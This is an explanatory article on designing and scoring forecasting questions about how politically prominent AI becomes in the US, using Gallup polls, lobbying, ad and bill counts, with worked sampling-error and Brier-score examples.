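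Gallup's table rounds percentages to whole numbers, so it can seem to contradict the weighted counts in the full results. If 31 of 1,200 people named technology, the table would show 3 percent, but the counts would give 2.6 percent. The question's criteria should specify that the percentage printed in the table decides the outcome.

Finally, the writer has to decide what happens to the forecasting question if Gallup stops asking its poll question. Switching to another pollster can change the answer. In December 2025, about 70 percent of Americans named at least one economic issue in answer to AP-NORC's open question, which allowed five answers, compared with 35 percent in Gallup's poll that month. Cancelling the forecasting question is usually better than settling it with a number that measures something else.

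After these changes, the question might read:

> Will Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table show 3 percent or more for "Advancement of computers/technology" in any poll of US adults whose interviews begin in 2028? The question resolves on the whole number printed in the table. If Gallup has published fewer than nine such polls by February 28, 2029, and none has reached 3 percent, the question is void.

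Two careful people would now agree on the answer, but it could still be wrong about public opinion, because chance can push a poll over the threshold.

### A threshold that chance can cross

Suppose that 1.5 percent of Americans would name technology throughout 2028, so that nothing changes all year. Gallup interviews 1,000 people each month, and weighting gives a design effect of 1.7, so each poll is as precise as a simple random sample of about 588. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is:

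√(0.015 × 0.985 / 588) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points

The table shows 3 percent if the poll's figure is 2.5 or higher, which is 1 point above the true share, or two standard errors. A deviation at least that large in that direction happens about 2.3 percent of the time. With twelve separate samples, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is:

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹² ≈ 0.24

The question would therefore resolve YES in about one year in four even if public opinion had not changed. The actual chance is somewhat higher, because unusually high poll results are more common than the bell curve predicts when the true share is very small. An exact calculation with 588 respondents gives about 3.5 percent per poll and 35 percent for the year.

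Suppose instead that the question requires the printed figures from three consecutive polls to average at least 2.5 percent. A false YES would then require figures such as 3, 3 and 2 percent to occur by chance. For any given three polls, the probability of this is under 0.1 percent by the first method and about 0.2 percent by the exact one. A year contains ten sets of three consecutive polls, so the risk of a false YES is below 2 percent.

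Because of the averaging, if the true share rose to 3 percent in November and stayed there, the 2028 polls would probably not show it in time. If it rose in the spring, any given run of three polls would pass nearly nine times in ten, and there would be several runs. A real surge to 8 percent in a single month, like the one for war in the Middle East in April 2026, would also be enough if the two neighbouring months showed an asterisk or more, which seems right for an event of that size.

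### Failures that are specific to this subject

The most likely change to Gallup's table is a new category for AI. Suppose Gallup introduced one in 2028, and 2 percent of Americans named AI and 2 percent named technology. Adding the two gives 4 percent and a YES, while taking the larger gives 2 percent and a NO. Some people may have given both answers, so the true share lies between 2 and 4 percent. Under the rules of Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most*, the organisers would add the categories if they determined that no respondent was in both, and otherwise take the larger. Gallup's table does not show the overlap, so a simpler rule is to take the larger figure unless Gallup publishes a combined one.

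Long-running series can also end without warning. In February 2026 Gallup stopped publishing approval and favorability ratings of individual politicians, including the presidential approval series it had kept for more than eight decades, according to Axios' *Gallup's presidential approval ratings poll is ending after eight decades* (2026). Marquette Law School (2026) published an account by a researcher who was updating a database of approval ratings in January, found nothing new from Gallup by January 20, and assumed the figure was late. News of the cancellation came on February 11, so a forecasting question on January's rating could not have been resolved for weeks, and nobody outside Gallup would have known whether to wait. Gallup was still asking its most-important-problem question in July 2026, in a poll from the Gallup Poll Social Series, through which it had said its research would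 continue, as Washington Examiner's *Gallup to stop tracking presidential approval ratings after over 80 years* reports.

A source may keep publishing but stop reporting the measure a question depends on. In the AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025, some questions depended on risk ratings that OpenAI published for its own models, and OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April of that year. The question on persuasion never got an answer. AI Digest announced in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) that the question on chemical and biological weapons would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked that risk differently, but the final results list it as YES. A rule written in advance for changed categories would have prevented this reversal.

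Sponsored polls are a risk whenever a question's resolution criteria accept "any national poll". Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, released a December 2025 survey of 1,800 people on President Trump's relationship with the industry. When the survey asked who benefits most when the president makes AI policies, 49 percent chose "Big Tech" and 7 percent chose ordinary consumers and families. There is nothing improper about such a survey, but a group that wants AI to look like a leading issue could commission several and publish only the one that crosses a threshold. The criteria should name a regular poll series whose wording was set before the forecasting question was written.

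Trackers' counts of state AI bills for 2025 ranged from 210 to over 1,200, so the resolution criteria should name one tracker and specify whether to use its first published total or a later revision. Document searches should include "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as well as "AI".

People with a stake in the outcome can move some indicators by spending money. Two donors supplied more than a third of the money that Leading the Future had announced by April 2026, so a forecast of super PAC totals depends partly on what those donors plan to do. Money can also move prediction market prices. Fortune (2026) describes how wealthy partisans could bid up a candidate's odds to influence voters, and quotes Ben Schiffrin of the nonprofit Better Markets, who warned that one large bet could make a candidate look like the front-runner. A question about AI's prominence should therefore never resolve based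 on a market price.

Another article in Fortune (2026) discusses bets by people with nonpublic information, such as a campaign's internal polls. For AI questions, these people would be a pollster's staff or subscribers to an advertising tracker, who can see a number days or weeks before the public. Closing the question before the last interviews begin removes most of that advantage.

### Questions that already exist

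Most real-money betting on the 2026 midterms was on who would win. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that people had bet on 460 of the 470 congressional seats on the ballot. Most of the money went to a few key races, and the top five states accounted for 74 percent of the volume. Questions about how prominent an issue is are easier to find on Manifold and on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' estimates.

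Several forecasting questions are listed below. The first comes from Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*. The comparison with abortion started with Manifold's *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, and its June 2026 price comes from a page of the same title on CoinRithm, an aggregator. The other questions are Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* and *AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms*.

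| Question | What decides it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Americans naming AI or technology as the top problem, January 2028 | A poll figure | 19.3% (August 2025), 11.7% (July 2026) |
| AI at least as big an issue as abortion in 2028 | The author's judgement | 80% (December 2025), 82% (March 2026), 91.6% (June 2026) |
| The same, according to funding | Money given to groups on each issue | 75% (March 2026) |
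| AI at least as high as abortion among Gallup's top problems in 2028 | Gallup's percentages | 59% (December 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| AI among voters' top five issues before the 2028 election | Gallup's importance ratings | 66% (February 2026), 73% (April 2026) |
| AI a central issue in the 2026 midterms | A Forbes columnist's own verdict | 42% (March 2026) |

The three versions of the abortion question show how much the criteria matter. In March 2026 they traded at 82, 75 and 70 percent, although all three were about the same two issues in the same year. The blogger Scott Alexander will decide the first by weighing how much candidates talk about each issue, how much money interest groups receive, and how much of the "political conversation" each issue takes up. One trader warned on Manifold that the result is very subject to Alexander's judgement, so traders have to forecast both AI's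 prominence and his opinion of it.

The Gallup version avoids that problem but is affected by rounding. Between March and September 2026, technology tied or led abortion in three of Gallup's seven monthly tables, because both categories were at 1 percent or below. In July, however, about 18 people had named abortion and three had named technology. A question that counts a tie as YES could therefore resolve YES even if several times as many people named abortion.

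Under Manifold's rules for the top-five market, AI qualifies through related issues such as job losses and autonomous weapons, and issues are ranked by the share of voters who call them extremely or very important. Gallup's October 2026 list included data center construction, and traders could reasonably disagree about whether that is a related issue. There is also no rule for what happens if Gallup's 2028 list leaves AI out. The midterm question has a clear source but measures only one writer's judgment of his own prediction, since it resolves to whatever the columnist Rob Toews concludes when he reviews his predictions.

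Metaculus users have become more cautious about January 2028, but their estimate of 11.7 percent is still very high. In July 2026, 12 percent of Americans named immigration, and fewer than 0.5 percent named technology. The estimate therefore implies about an even chance that, within eighteen months, AI will be named as often as immigration was. A crisis could cause that, but the monthly figures show no sign of such growth. One reason users gave for a lower estimate was that all technology answers together had stayed below 0.5 percent for years.

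Forecasters also overestimated the result of an earlier question of this kind. Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, 421 people took part in the AI Digest survey, which asked what share of Americans would name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2 percent, more than four times the level when the survey ran. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the result as 0.625 percent. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most* gave a closer estimate of 1.15 percent. Some people who forecast more than 5 percent expected job losses and fears about AI safety to raise public concern quickly. Epoch AI suspects that many others chose round numbers.

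The result also depended on how to count an asterisk in Gallup's data, which the criteria didn't specify. The answer was the average of Gallup's latest four monthly figures, which included an asterisk for November and 1 percent for December. An average of 0.625 means that the four figures added up to 2.5. That total fits counting each asterisk as 0.5 if one of the months was at 1 percent, or as 0.25 if two were. Counting asterisks as zero would have given an average of 0.25 or 0.5, so Manifold's 0.21–0.5 percent bracket would have won instead of its 0.51–1 percent bracket.

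### Judgement calls and scoring

Some worthwhile forecasting questions can't be resolved with a published number. *Long list of AI questions* separates questions rigorous enough for a site like Metaculus from looser ones that suit Manifold. For questions without a clear source, it proposes a "resolution council", a group that investigates and makes a judgement. A council would be a better judge of "Will AI be a major issue in 2028?" than a single author, particularly if its members vote separately and publish their reasons. Forecasters would still have to predict how the council will judge, so the question should list the evidence its members will consider.

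Good definitions reduce the amount of judgement required. Manifold's *Will an American presidential candidate in 2028 run on a platform that* counts someone as a candidate if they take part in at least one major-party primary debate, or poll above 3 percent in at least two reputable general election polls after January 1, 2028. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* lists two poll wordings that it will accept, so a small change by YouGov would not wreck the question. (It measures opinion of AI and would be no help in tracking salience.)

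Once a question resolves, the usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. In its common form for yes-or-no questions:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives a 10 percent chance that Gallup's technology category will reach 3 percent next year, and Ben gives 40 percent. If it doesn't reach 3 percent, Ana scores 0.1² = 0.01 and Ben scores 0.4² = 0.16. If it does, Ana scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens. One result is weak evidence of who forecasts better, so tournaments average scores over many questions.

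A noisy question limits how well anyone can do. In the example of a steady 1.5 percent share, a forecaster who knew the true share exactly would give the any-month question a 24 percent chance. Her expected score would be 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.18, not much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. On the three-poll average, her expected score would be 0.02 or less. Scores on the any-month question would depend mostly on luck with sampling error, and only a little on how well forecasters understand public opinion.

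### Six draft questions

The draft questions below cover six kinds of indicator, and the same rules apply to all of them. Each question resolves on the first figure published, as the publisher rounded it, even if the publisher later revises it. "AI" includes "artificial intelligence", as well as "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they mean the same technology. If the source publishes nothing by the deadline, the question is void rather than resolving NO.

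1. *Open question.* Will Gallup's "Advancement of computers/technology" category average 2.5 percent or more over any three consecutive most-important-problem polls whose interviews begin in 2027? An asterisk counts as 0.25 and a dash as zero. If Gallup adds a category for AI, the larger of the two figures counts, unless Gallup prints a combined one. The deadline is February 29, 2028, and the question is void if Gallup has published fewer than nine polls and the average has not reached the threshold. *Base rate:* the highest average from November 2025 to October 2026 was 1 percent, in August to October.

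2. *Closed list.* Will at least 5 percent of voters choose AI as the biggest issue facing the country in two or more of Puck's monthly polls in 2027? Only the first choice counts. If Puck splits AI into several options, their shares are added together, which is safe here because each voter picks one option. The question is void if Puck publishes fewer than four such polls by February 29, 2028. The Economist/YouGov poll of November 9–11, 2026, also has a table called "Most Important Issue", but it is not a safe substitute, because the pollster's October surveys asked voters to answer in their own words. *Base rate:* 1 percent in April 2026 and 2 percent in July.

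3. *Lobbying.* Will the number of clients that lobby the federal government on AI grow by at least 15 percent from 2026 to 2027? On March 1, 2028, the resolver searches the public database of quarterly reports for both years and counts the distinct clients whose descriptions of specific issues contain a term for AI. Running both searches on the same day with the same terms removes any dispute about the baseline. *Base rate:* Public Citizen's count, which uses a wider search, grew by 38 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025.

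4. *Advertisements.* Will AI or data centers be among the top 15 issues in either party's advertising for House or Senate races in 2028? The source is the first report after July 1, 2028, in which the Wesleyan Media Project publishes such lists by party and chamber. The category's name must mention AI or data centers, so "energy policy" and "business" do not count. Lists of ten or more issues are acceptable. The deadline is election day, November 7, 2028. *Base rate:* neither subject was on any of the four lists for 2026, which covered advertising up to August 2.

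5. *Legislation.* Will MultiState report at least 1,800 AI-related state bills for 2027? The first full-year total that it publishes by March 31, 2028, counts, and "more than 1,800" is enough. The question is void if MultiState announces a change in what it counts. *Base rate:* 634 bills in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025. The fairer comparison is with 2025, because nearly every legislature meets in odd-numbered years.

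6. *Votes.* Will at least 5 percent of voters in NBC News' national exit poll of 2028 choose AI as the issue that mattered most to their vote for president? The question must offer a fixed list and allow one choice. If the list does not include AI, the answer is NO, because the pollsters will have judged that other issues mattered more. The deadline is December 31, 2028. *Base rate:* the list in the 2024 exit poll had five issues, and AI was not among them. In TrueDot's survey after the 2026 midterms, 3 percent chose data centers from a list of 15.

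Search data are left out here because a Google Trends value depends on the day and the period of the download, and because nobody has yet shown which AI searches are political. A question could compare two periods within one download, made by the resolver on a fixed date, but it would have no useful base rate until someone had tested the search terms. Campaign money is left out because so few donors control it.

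A wealthy group could also influence the answer to the fourth question by running enough cheap commercials about data centers to put the subject on a list of 15, since the lists rank issues by the share of airings that mention them. But the commercials would be public, and the Wesleyan project could identify the sponsor.

### Whether to combine them in an index

Averaging the growth rates of several indicators to get a single number for AI's political prominence gives too much influence to the least reliable series. From 2024 to 2025, the number of clients lobbying on AI rose by 25 percent, MultiState's count of bills rose by 91 percent, and Gallup's technology figure, averaged over the last four months of each year, rose by 64 percent, from 0.38 to 0.625 percent. The average of the three increases is 60 percent. Gallup's increase amounted to two or three more people per thousand, which is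 within sampling error, yet it added more than twice as much to the average as the increase of about 200 lobbying clients.

Dividing each change by the series' usual variation would help, but most of the AI series are only three or four years old, so their usual variation is unknown. Researchers could derive the weights from the data, as Rafe and Das did with their search terms. Their method gives the most weight to series that move together. Lobbying, bills and hearings do so partly because they respond to the same government activity, so the index would mostly measure activity in Washington. Weights based on how well each indicator predicts election results would be better in principle, but AI has been a visible issue in only one national election.

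Two indexes would be more useful than one. The first would measure the public's attention to AI, using the open question, the closed list and the exit poll. The second would measure attention in organised politics, using lobbying, advertisements and bills. Equal weights within each index are defensible unless there is evidence for better ones. In 2025 the second index would have risen steeply while the first hardly moved, and a combined index would hide that difference.

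A simpler approach is to count how many of the six questions resolve YES. Each has a threshold set in advance, so a series that rises sharply can add at most one to the total. But the answers are related, and forecasters who bet on the total need to account for that. Suppose each question has a 20 percent chance of YES. If the six were independent, the chance of four or more would be about 2 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance of an AI crisis that would raise each question's chance to 80 percent, and that each has about a 13 percent chance otherwise. Each question still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of four or more is now about 9 percent. Most of that 9 percent comes from the crisis, so someone forecasting a high total should spend more time on how likely a crisis is than on the trend in any one indicator.
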